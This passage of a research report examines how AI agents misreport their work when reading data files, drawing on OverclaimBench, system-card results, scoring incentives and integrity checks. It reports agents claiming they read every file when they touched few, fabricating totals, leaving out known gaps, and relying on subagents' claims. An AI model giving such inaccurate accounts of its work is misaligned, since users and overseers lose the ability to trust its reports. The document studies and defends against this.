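| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 39.7 | 56.4 | 96.2 |

Grok-4.6 would rank best in a test that counted only false statements, but it usually didn't mention that a file went unread. Claude Opus 5 usually either admitted that it hadn't read the file or falsely claimed a complete review.

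In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. An omission can be harder to spot than a false claim. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the model's context, and the model left out that it had touched only 136 of them.

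### What the users would have missed

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents missed 32.4% of the defects in runs where they touched every file, 42.0% in runs labelled as omissions, and 58.2% in runs with an explicit overclaim.

Agents miss defects mainly because they haven't read the relevant text, not because they make the false claim. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%) than those that made the false claim, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews with defects that were hard to find. Admitting a gap lets the user know that somebody still needs to check the rest, but it isn't a sign of a better review.

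Reading a file didn't always help either. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the defective proofs and asked it to sign it off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it was given.

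### How far the OverclaimBench rates apply

Every file in OverclaimBench was readable, so the benchmark measures how agents report on their reviews, not how well they parse files. Agents gave a misleading report in 80.4% of incomplete reviews. This figure does not estimate how often an agent will give a false answer about a malformed CSV file, because an agent that gets an error message has a much clearer sign of trouble than one that stops reading after 136 files.

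Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The overclaiming rates therefore shouldn't be applied to a request to total one small file. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the benchmark harder for Anthropic's models.

In other respects, the benchmark probably understates the problem. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% included less than half of the measurable lines, but the benchmark could not label them as misleading. The judge's labels were consistent, though consistent labels can still be wrong. When it judged each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same label every time in 91.1% of cases, and most of the disagreements were about whether a run was an omission or an explicit overclaim.

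### Why a false report does not prove intent to deceive

An agent deceives somebody on purpose only if it internally represents its report as false and gives it in order to mislead. The OverclaimBench labels only compare the report with the files touched, and Smyth and colleagues say their definition involves no inference about intent. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but they define it as a final report that implies more success than the run achieved. Their GPT-5 run with the moderation rules meets that definition, even though the model submitted its answer before the error arrived.

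The same is true of the Claude Sonnet 5 run with 240 proofs. The agent may have known that it had read only one. But if it had run a single command over the whole folder and the tool had cut off the output, it could have believed that it had read them all. The number of touched files would be the same in both cases. The commands and their output could help distinguish the two cases, but the final report could not.

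Delegation creates another way for a model to be wrong about its own work. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are agents that do part of the work and report back. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to 183. When a review was incomplete, the main agent may sometimes have relied on a subagent's report that it had read its share.

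Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in conference slides on their study, argue that the behaviour differs from ordinary hallucination because the record often shows the model recognising a failure and then deciding to substitute or invent something. The GPT-5 run with the missing dose is a good example. It is strong evidence that the model had the relevant information, but weaker evidence of a motive, because the model was also instructed to answer with one of two doses. A program with no representation of the user's beliefs could follow the same steps.

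Comparing an agent's behaviour under different conditions can reveal more about its motive than reading a single run. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares 477 versions of tasks that put pressure on an agent with matched versions that do not. Across nine models, the cases its judge labelled deceptive were concentrated in tasks with instructions from an authority or with corrupted tools or files. Some agents claimed to have finished after a failed step, while others left out limitations they knew about. If false reports become more common under pressure, they are less likely to be random mistakes. But pressure could also distract a model from an error or make it follow a format more strictly, so an increase wouldn't prove an intention to deceive.

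### How scoring can reward guessing

A widely discussed explanation for unsupported answers is that models learn to guess because tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. A model that has a probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above 0. For example, an agent that can't open orders.csv and is asked which of two regions leads would score 0.5 on average if it picked at random, but 0 if it reported the failed read.

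A penalty for wrong answers changes this, as in TrustSQL's scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. The average value of a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average by guessing, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Picking a region at random would be worth −1.

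The effect on a whole test can be large. Two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 8 right. With no penalty, the guessing model scores 68 and the cautious one 60. With the penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the guessing model's score falls to −28, while the cautious model still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh so many tests that reward guessing. Giving a model access to search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than "I don't know" when the search fails. The same incentive applies when a model fails to read a file.

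Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a real example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

### Objections to the scoring explanation

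The mathematics is sound, but it explains some failures with data files better than others. An exact total is almost impossible to guess, so right-or-wrong scoring gives a model almost no reward for inventing one. A model might learn to guess on questions where guesses often succeed and then keep guessing on questions where they don't, but that is an extra assumption.

A scoring rule also can't make a model abstain if it hasn't detected a problem. An agent that adds up version B may assign high confidence to its total of 400 and would answer even if wrong answers were heavily penalized. The argument is therefore most relevant to models that detected the gap.

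A test that checks only the final number gives no extra points for claiming "I read every file", so this kind of scoring doesn't by itself explain why models overclaim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the people or models that grade agents' work may prefer reports that sound complete, so admitting a gap could lower the score. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. If so, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only later, on longer and more tedious tasks. They did not test either explanation.

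Other causes may contribute. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that some errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern the model could learn. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, accepts the scoring argument but also attributes overconfidence to fine-tuning that makes models' predictions more certain, and to models' inability to distinguish a lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the question. The OverclaimBench results also vary more between models than a single shared incentive would suggest. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 41% of its incomplete runs, compared with about 4% for GPT-5.6-luna.

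### What is known about training

Researchers have established that common benchmarks reward guessing and that models often answer without evidence. The claim that the benchmarks caused this behaviour is an inference. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on it or use its scores to choose training methods or models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, similarly states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing.

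In the *Nature* paper's experiments, four existing models were given 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the paper's code. This can test how a finished model responds to instructions, but not how training affected its tendency to guess. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with different penalties for wrong answers, then give them unreadable files and compare their reports.

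Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the best evidence about training, since OpenAI knows how it trained the model and outsiders can only guess. OpenAI then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

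## Can training or instructions make models admit a failed read?

OpenAI's results suggest that training can make a model admit some failures, but later models lost some of the improvement. The best-documented attempt is in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

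### Rewarding models for admitting failure

OpenAI concentrated on situations in which earlier models had often made false claims. The orders.csv equivalents in this table are made up.

| Training task | Obstacle | Equivalent for orders.csv |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a broken tool | The tool is disabled or returns error codes | The file reader returns an error, as with version A |
| Answering with an input missing | The request lacks important content, such as an image | The user asks for total revenue but attaches no file |
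| Impossible coding | The agent has no network access, for example, or the job is too large | The revenue figures are on a server that the agent can't reach |

When a task is impossible, any claim of success is false, so a grader is less likely to reward a made-up total.

OpenAI then compared the new model with o3. It counted a response as deceptive if the response misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. For the missing-image test, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts.

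| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken browsing tools | Deceptive responses (%) | 61 | 11 |
| Missing images | Deceptive responses (%) | 87 | 9 |
| Impossible coding tasks | Deceptive responses (%) | 47 | 17 |
| AbstentionBench | Recall (%), higher is better | 44 | 53 |

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether a model declines to answer questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable. The model o3 abstained on 44% of these questions and gpt-5-thinking on 53%. Missed abstentions therefore fell from 56% to 47%, or by about a sixth, while deceptive responses fell by 82% when tools were broken and by 90% when images were missing.

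The tests with the largest gains closely resemble the training tasks, so the model may have learned to recognise a few situations without becoming much more cautious in general. The results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, in the same card fit this explanation. gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, leaving about 5% unanswered, while o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, leaving almost none. But AbstentionBench questions may also be harder to recognise as unanswerable than a question about an absent image, in which case even a generally cautious model would improve less on them.

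The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways and OpenAI reports no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks. Still, gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 with 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding test.

### Results for later OpenAI models

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

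| Test | GPT-5.1 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing images, strict output format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing images, lenient output format | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6 | 25.6 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |

GPT-5.2 tried to answer most of the questions about images it didn't have. OpenAI traced part of the problem to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of abstaining. A program that asks for total revenue as a single number creates the same conflict with version A. Guo and colleagues similarly found that removing format requirements made several models report more failures with unreadable files.

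The format can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54.0% when the format was lenient. GPT-5.1 did equally well with both formats, so a strict format doesn't necessarily make a model answer. Some of the increase on coding tasks may be less serious. GPT-5.2 tended to build the missing software from scratch when a request didn't match the code it had been given. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model didn't falsely claim success.

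The broken-browser test is the easiest to follow over time because OpenAI describes it in much the same way in both cards. The rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were 11%, 9.4% and 9.1%. For the missing-image test, OpenAI counted deceptive responses in August 2025, but in December it counted attempts to answer and split the results by output format. A clearly labelled guess is an attempt to answer but not necessarily deceptive, so the apparent rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 may come partly from the new measure. OpenAI scored GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the same way, so the change in measure doesn't affect the rise between those two models. The December results for deception leave out AbstentionBench.

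OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report chat deception results from ordinary ChatGPT conversations instead of tests with missing images and broken tools. OpenAI takes conversations with the previous model, has the new model write a new last reply, and labels the new replies automatically. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on some kinds of deception and worse on others. It appeared to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that some of these cases are false alarms caused by removing identifying details from the conversations.

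This method covers a wider range of real use but reveals little about failed reads. If one conversation in 1,000 involved an unreadable file and the model invented an answer every time, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Outside tests provide some evidence about failed reads. In Vohra's test, GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis about half the time when the medical image was missing.

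OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The card's safety overview emphasises staying within authorised limits, but an agent could do that and still report a total for an empty file. The overview gives no rate for missing images or broken tools.

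OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI measured deception rates in ordinary traffic, for models up to GPT-5.2, by having another model read the reasoning and flag signs of deception. A newer model could get a lower rate with this method because it is more honest or because its reasoning includes less evidence of deception.

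### Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic's April 2026 safety report, *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview*, has a closer counterpart to the missing-input tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on the report, lists scores for "input hallucination", which appears to mean acting as if a missing tool or input were there. Mythos Preview scored 84.8% when it lacked a capability it needed, up from 61.8% for the best earlier model, and 93.8% when it lacked context, up from 80.8%.

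If these scores are the share of responses without an invention, Mythos Preview still invented something in about 15% and 6% of the tests. According to the notes, earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results, as if a database had run a query. Mythos Preview instead told the user that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. *Section 4a*, from the same set of notes, lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

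*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) is a third-party summary of the card that Anthropic published in June for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the summary, Anthropic drew on 886 internal sessions to describe recurring failures, including guesses presented as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. These descriptions don't show how often the failures happen, but they are evidence that the problem persisted in a newer model. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading report in about three-quarters of the reviews it left incomplete.

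OpenAI and Anthropic ran these evaluations on their own models and decide which tests to publish. The results are good evidence of how two models differ on the same test, but weaker evidence of how a model will behave with unfamiliar files. Scores from the two companies can't be compared.

### Telling the model not to invent data

A user can't retrain a model but can change its instructions. In RetryRealistic, a test environment with deliberately broken tools, Kaynar and colleagues added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. In a separate experiment, they removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome, then the share of runs with particular faults that ended in fabrication. A dash means they reported no separate figure.

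| | Standard (%) | With honesty instruction (%) | Without reasoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 45.6 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 41.4 | 28.9 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 13.7 | 25.6 |
| Fabricated: permission denied | 15 | 6 | – |
| Fabricated: login required | 13 | 7 | – |
| Fabricated: network error | 14 | 10 | – |
| Fabricated: malformed output | 16 | – | 28 |
| Fabricated: partial data | 38 | 40 | 52 |

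Across 2,100 runs, the honesty instruction prevented about 75 fabrications but also about 15 correct answers. That makes the extra sentence or two worth adding, but nearly all of the benefit came from faults with a visible error. With partial data, the fabrication rate went from 38% to 40%, which could be chance.

The instruction's wording helps explain why. With version A of orders.csv, the agent has no revenue figures, so the instruction clearly tells it to say so. With version B, the total of 400 did come from a tool, so an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows can report it and judge that it has complied. The wording also might not prevent a substitution with version D, because code that adds up the order numbers does return 21.

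A more specific warning might help with missing columns. Shi and colleagues report that telling models about possible faults in the data significantly raised their scores on TrustDABench, the benchmark of unanswerable questions about tables. Stronger models gained more, but scores stayed low. The paper gives neither the new scores nor the wording of the warning, so the gain can't be compared with the effect of the honesty instruction. It is also unclear whether the warned models refused more questions they could have answered.

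Shi and colleagues argue against relying on such warnings, because a prompt would have to list every way data can go wrong. A user who already knows that the revenue column is missing can mention it, but hardly needs the warning. The researchers would prefer models to check throughout an analysis whether the data still support the next step, and to stop if they don't.

### Removing step-by-step reasoning

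When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without writing out their reasoning first, fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points. It rose for all four models and all nine types of fault. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the additional fabrications almost entirely replaced honest failures.

They conclude that reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete before using it. An agent that has loaded version C might write "the order numbers skip from 2 to 4" and investigate instead of going straight to its next action. The large rise with malformed output is consistent with this, since the text may show signs of damage.

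Another possible explanation is that agents without reasoning submitted answers in runs that would otherwise have ended without one. The "honest failure" category includes runs that ended without an answer, so this would raise fabrication even if the agents noticed just as many faults. The published totals can't separate the two effects.

In either case, a user who turns reasoning off to save time or money may get more false answers without seeing any drop in correct ones. Even with reasoning on, agents fabricated in 38% of runs with partial data, and o3, which also reasons before answering, gave deceptive responses to 87% of the questions with missing images.

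### Needless refusals and questions

A model that refused every question would get perfect recall on AbstentionBench, since recall counts only the questions on which it should abstain. Researchers therefore have to weigh any gain in honesty against refusals of questions that the data can answer. TrustDABench doesn't count these refusals separately.

Whether an instruction does more good than harm depends on how often files fail. Suppose a company sends a model 1,000 files, 20 of which are unreadable. Suppose also that an instruction reduces the number of invented answers from 10 to 3 but makes the model refuse 1% of the 980 good files. The company avoids seven false answers and gets about ten needless refusals. The instruction is worthwhile if a false answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as a needless refusal, which is probably true for a sales total that goes into a budget.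 Kaynar and colleagues report the effect of their instruction only for runs with an inserted fault, so they don't show how much harm it would do on good files.

Asking too many questions is a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it measured for GPT-5.4, because its earlier research had found this behaviour in GPT-5.1. A model given version D needs to ask where the revenue figures are, but asking "Would you like me to add up the revenue column?" when the file is intact only delays the answer.

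Removing needless questions without losing useful ones can be hard. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's answers were more precise when the conversation already contained enough information, but that it was worse at asking for context when something might be missing. A model tuned this way might analyse intact files with fewer needless questions but be more likely to guess when a column is absent, though nobody has tested that with data files.

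OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* describes a sensible compromise in which the model uses context to fill routine gaps and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI's claim that Astra does this better than earlier models still needs testing on damaged data. The approach also depends on the model recognising which gaps matter. In orders.csv, a blank region for order 5 doesn't affect total revenue, but it does affect which region leads, because moving that order's 90 from North to South would put South ahead by 480 to 320.

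### Why models can pass image tests and fail on tables

GPT-5 gave deceptive responses to only 9% of questions with missing images. The newer GPT-5.5 got no credit on about two-thirds of the unanswerable questions in TrustDABench, but this doesn't contradict the GPT-5 result.

A missing image is easy to detect because the model only has to check whether it received one. A missing revenue column is harder to detect because the table still has rows, headers and other numbers, which code can add up without an error. To abstain, the model has to work out which column the question needs and recognise that no other column can replace it. Contradictory values are even harder to detect because every column is present and the model has to compare entries that each look normal. In TrustDABench, models almost never flagged them.

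Training may widen the difference. OpenAI describes removing images and breaking tools during training, but it doesn't mention deleting columns from spreadsheets or adding contradictory rows. The small improvement on AbstentionBench suggests practice with one kind of missing input may not help much with another. Training on damaged tables might work as well as training on missing images did, but a developer would probably have to include contradictions and partial data, not just deleted columns.

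The scoring differs too. TrustDABench gives no credit for an answer that ignores a gap in the data, whatever the reason, while OpenAI's test checked for responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. A model that mistakes order numbers for revenue would fail the first test but might pass the second. Image tests don't always produce low rates either. GPT-5.2 tried to answer at least 54% of the questions about missing images.

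## Which checks catch a bad read before it becomes an answer?

Models often overlook a missing column or a lost row, but an ordinary program can test for both before the analysis starts. This is called an integrity check, and it tests whether the loaded data are complete and as expected. Simple integrity checks catch three of the four damaged versions of orders.csv. They can't catch version B, which stops cleanly after order 3, unless someone supplies a figure from outside the file, such as the number of orders it should contain.

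### A procedure in eight steps

The procedure below uses two kinds of outside evidence, a hash and a control total. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. A control total is a sum that the sender calculates from the original records and supplies separately.

```
load_checked(path, needed_columns, sender):

 1. if the file is missing or has 0 bytes            -> STOP
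 2. if its size or hash differs from the sender's    -> STOP
    if the sender gave neither                       -> WARN
 3. decode the bytes in the stated encoding
    if any byte is invalid                           -> STOP
 4. parse strictly, with stated delimiter, quotes and header
    if every row parses                              -> go to 6
 5. parse again and save the rejected rows
    report their number, line numbers and text       -> STOP
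 6. if a needed column is absent or appears twice    -> STOP
 7. if the row count or control total differs        -> STOP
    if the sender gave neither                       -> WARN
 8. if a needed value is missing or of the wrong type -> STOP
    if a value is outside its usual range            -> WARN

 return the rows, the warnings and the counts
```

STOP halts the calculation, but the agent can still look for another copy, ask for a new export or propose a repair. If the parser rejects two rows out of 50,000, the user may decide to go on without them, but the agent shouldn't decide that alone.

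A check should stop the program if the fault would leave the answer without support, and otherwise give a warning. The program can't compute total revenue without a revenue column, so it has to stop. An order worth 20,000 might be a typing error or a real sale, so a warning is enough. A missing value should stop the program only if the answer depends on that value, as in the earlier example of a blank region.

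If a program stopped at every oddity, people would soon get annoyed and switch it off. A region called "North-East", for example, would be new to orders.csv but not necessarily wrong. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that existing validation methods raised many false alarms on text columns in production data and often needed a person to step in.

The program should return its row counts and total even when every check passes. The user can then compare a result such as "six rows loaded, none rejected, total 800" with their own records.

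### The procedure applied to orders.csv

| Version | Check that fails | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (scrambled bytes) | Step 2 if the sender gave a hash, otherwise step 3 | Stop |
| B (ends after order 3) | Step 2 or 7, and only with figures from outside | Stop with those figures, otherwise a warning that nothing confirms completeness |
| C (extra field in order 3) | Step 4, and step 5 identifies line 4 of the file | Stop |
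| D (no revenue column) | Step 6 | Stop |

Step 3 catches version A only if the code sticks to one encoding. Latin-1 assigns a character to every byte, so a program that falls back on it can decode any scrambled file. The parser then receives garbage, and the fault can only show up later, probably as a missing column.

Version B passes every internal check. The file exists and has 59 bytes, it decodes, and every row has three fields. All the columns are there, the order numbers run from 1 to 3 without a gap, and the revenue figures are plausible. The three remaining orders also happen to have the same minimum (80), maximum (200) and average (133.33) as the full six. Only the row count and the total differ, and the file contains no record of what they should be.

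The program could detect the loss if it had the intact file's size (94 bytes with one-byte line endings), hash, row count (six) or total (800) from a source other than the damaged copy. The row count is probably the easiest for a user to supply. Even a rough estimate helps. If last month's export had 50,000 rows and this one has 20,000, the program should at least warn the user.

A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed. If the export program wrote only three orders and then hashed the result, version B would pass step 2. A row count or total from the original sales database would still catch the error. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes a similar problem in systems that regularly retrain machine-learning models. Engineers test the retrained model on a sample held back from the same data. If a fault in the data also affects that sample, the model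 passes the test and then performs badly in use.

For data that a program downloads, Kuznetsov and colleagues propose a delivery manifest, a machine-readable list of what the program requested, what it received and what it dropped. For version B, the manifest would show a request for orders 1 to 6 and a delivery of orders 1 to 3. Two incidents in their catalogue explain the proposal:

- A retrieval tool checked only the start date of a request that ended in the future. It returned the time steps that existed, reported success for the whole period and saved the short file under the full date range, so later requests got the same gap.
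- Another tool stored its downloads without recording which months they covered. It then used a June–August file to answer a request for all months, and the truncated record became the baseline for comparing several climate models.

A control total can also help check a repair, as in version C. After the strict parser stops at "3,North,200,rush", an agent could propose dropping the fourth field. If the repaired table has six rows and adds up to the sender's total of 800, the repair is probably right. Without those figures, the agent wouldn't know whether "rush" was a delivery note or the extra comma had pushed the real revenue into another column.

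One matching figure isn't enough to confirm that a table was read correctly. In the earlier example, the revenue column slips down by a row but still adds up to 800. The row count reveals the error because the table now has seven rows, and separate control totals for North (410) and South (390) would reveal it too.

Step 6 is reliable only if its list of needed columns is correct. A model that writes the list after seeing version D's headers could decide that it needs order_id, and the check would pass. The list should therefore come from the question or a fixed description of the file, before the model sees the headers. The program should also look for duplicates in the original header line, because pandas renames the second of two columns with the same name.

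### Counting rejected rows with DuckDB

DuckDB's documentation lists six kinds of error that its CSV reader detects: a value that doesn't fit the column's type, too few fields, too many fields, an unclosed quotation mark, an overlong line and an invalid encoding. By default, the reader stops at the first error. With `ignore_errors`, it drops bad rows and continues. With `store_rejects`, it also records each error in a temporary table called `reject_errors`.

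For version C, the commands could look like this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM read_csv('orders.csv',
    delim = ',', quote = '"', header = true,
    columns = {'order_id': 'INTEGER', 'region': 'VARCHAR',
               'revenue': 'INTEGER'},
    store_rejects = true);

SELECT line, error_type, csv_line FROM reject_errors;
```

The first command returns five orders. The second should return one row:

| line | error_type | csv_line |
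| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | TOO MANY COLUMNS | 3,North,200,rush |

With this option on, the load skips bad rows instead of failing. A program that never runs the second command gets a total of 600 and no warning, just as with `ignore_errors`. The procedure therefore parses strictly first and saves rejected rows only after a failure.

The number of entries in the table can also differ from the number of lost rows. A line with two errors gets two entries, so the program should count distinct lines. The `rejects_limit` setting caps the number of entries, but DuckDB applies no cap by default.

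A bad value in a column that the query doesn't use raises no error, because DuckDB never tries to convert it. Suppose order 5's revenue is entered as "ninety" and the program ignores errors. A query that counts orders by region reads only the region column and counts all six orders. A query that adds up revenue drops order 5 and returns 710. A report that combined the two would list six orders but the revenue of only five. The check should therefore read every column, even if the analysis needs just one.

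Rows can also disappear without counting as errors. In the test with four cafés described earlier, DuckDB's automatic format detection skipped all but the last line of the file. A second temporary table, `reject_scans`, records the delimiter, the header setting and how many rows the reader skipped at the top, which could help explain such a loss. A more general check is to add up the loaded rows, the rejected lines and the header. If no field contains a line break, the total should equal the number of lines in the file. For version C, that is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

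### Schema validation for CSV and JSON

A schema is a written description of the columns and values that a file should have. For JSON, the usual format is JSON Schema. This one describes the orders:

```json
{
  "type": "array",
  "minItems": 6,
  "maxItems": 6,
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["order_id", "region", "revenue"],
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
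      "region": {"enum": ["North", "South"]},
      "revenue": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
    }
  }
}
```

A validator would reject a JSON copy of version D because the schema's "required" line lists revenue and every order lacks that field. Without that line, the schema would accept the orders, since the "properties" block only sets rules for fields that are present. The validator would also reject a well-formed list of three orders, but only because whoever wrote the schema knew there should be six.

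CSV files need an extra step because every value starts as text. Table Schema, a format from the Frictionless Data project, lists each column's name, type and limits, such as a minimum value. A validator converts the text to the listed types and tests it against the limits. The project's format for describing whole files has fields for the size in bytes and the hash, so a sender can supply the figures for step 2 with the schema.

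A schema can't tell whether a value is true. If order 3 says 20 instead of 200, it is still a number above zero.

### Evidence from production systems

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google uses to check the data going into its machine-learning models. The system compares incoming data with a schema and reports anomalies. Hundreds of product teams use it to check several petabytes of data a day. This wide use is good evidence that automatic checks are practical on a very large scale, but it doesn't show how many faults the system misses.

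Later work concentrated on reducing false alarms. On data from Instagram, the method in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* had, on average, 2.1 times the precision of a baseline, where precision is the share of alarms that point to real faults. Song's method learns patterns for machine-generated text values from a large collection of existing data, and part of the technology is now in a Microsoft product.

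These systems were designed for data that arrive regularly, often in similar batches. When a user uploads a single spreadsheet, the program has no earlier batches to compare it with, so checks that need no history, such as strict parsing and required columns, carry over much better than checks for unusual values.

### How common shortcuts hide the fault

Models often write code with settings that keep a program running when the data are bad. With each setting in this table, the program returns a believable total instead of a visible error.

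| Shortcut | Fault | Reported total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip bad lines | Version C | 600 |
| Turn unconvertible values into blanks | Order 3 reads "200 dollars" | 600 |
| Fill short rows with blanks | The file breaks off at "3,No" | 200 |
| Catch every error and continue with an empty table | Version A | 0 |

Pandas skips bad lines or blanks out values it can't convert only on request. But it fills short rows with blanks by default and ignores blanks when it sums a column, so the missing revenue for order 3 causes no error.

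These shortcuts are harmless if the program counts what they change. If the revenue column has no blanks before a conversion and one blank afterwards, the conversion has lost a value. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend running automatic checks after each operation, including one for a rise in missing values.

Catching every error is the worst of the four because it removes the message that would have made the model stop. The code needs only a few lines:

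```python
try:
    orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
except Exception:
    orders = pd.DataFrame({"region": [], "revenue": []})

print(orders["revenue"].sum())
```

With version A, this prints 0. The model can then quote a real tool output, and a user could conclude that the company sold nothing. In one of the Earth-science systems, a software update broke the tool that searched the scientific literature. The system recorded each crash as a search with no results and told users that it had found no relevant documents. The group later discovered the cause from 28 identical errors in the logs.

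Another of the group's systems now checks that the table it needs exists before it calculates anything. If the table is missing, the system returns an "unavailable" record, because the group reasoned that readers take an empty result to mean there is no effect. The group added this check after a report drew conclusions about daily extremes from monthly averages.

### Checking the answer against the tool record

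Checks can also run after the analysis. Kaynar and colleagues tested this in RetryRealistic with a Monitor that combines fixed code and a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error appears in a run, the second model reviews every later step and can send the agent advice up to five times. When the agent submits its answer, the Monitor applies up to four checks.

| Check | How it works | Answer that it should catch |
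| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | Code extracts the main values and objects if none appears in any tool output | An invented total of 742 for version A |
| Surface | If there is no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result | "Revenue is uneven across regions" |
| Recompute | Code recalculates a sum, average or count from the rows the agent retrieved | A total of 850 from the intact file |
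| Drift | The second model judges whether the answer addresses a different question | Order counts in place of revenue for version D |

The recompute check runs before the grounding check can reject an answer. Otherwise, the Monitor might reject a correct total of 800 because it appears in none of the six rows. The grounding check rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tool outputs, so an answer with one genuine figure and one invented figure could pass.

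Grounding and recomputing would also miss the error if an agent added up version D's order numbers and reported 21 as revenue. The sum is right and comes from the file, so only the drift check could catch it.

The Monitor improved the results overall but did little about partial data:

| Set-up | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Fabricated, partial data only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
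| No Monitor | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 | 38.3 |
| Full Monitor | 56.3 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 40.7 |

Across 2,100 runs, the full Monitor added about 225 correct answers and removed about 137 fabrications. The honesty instruction from the same study prevented about half as many fabrications and added no correct answers.

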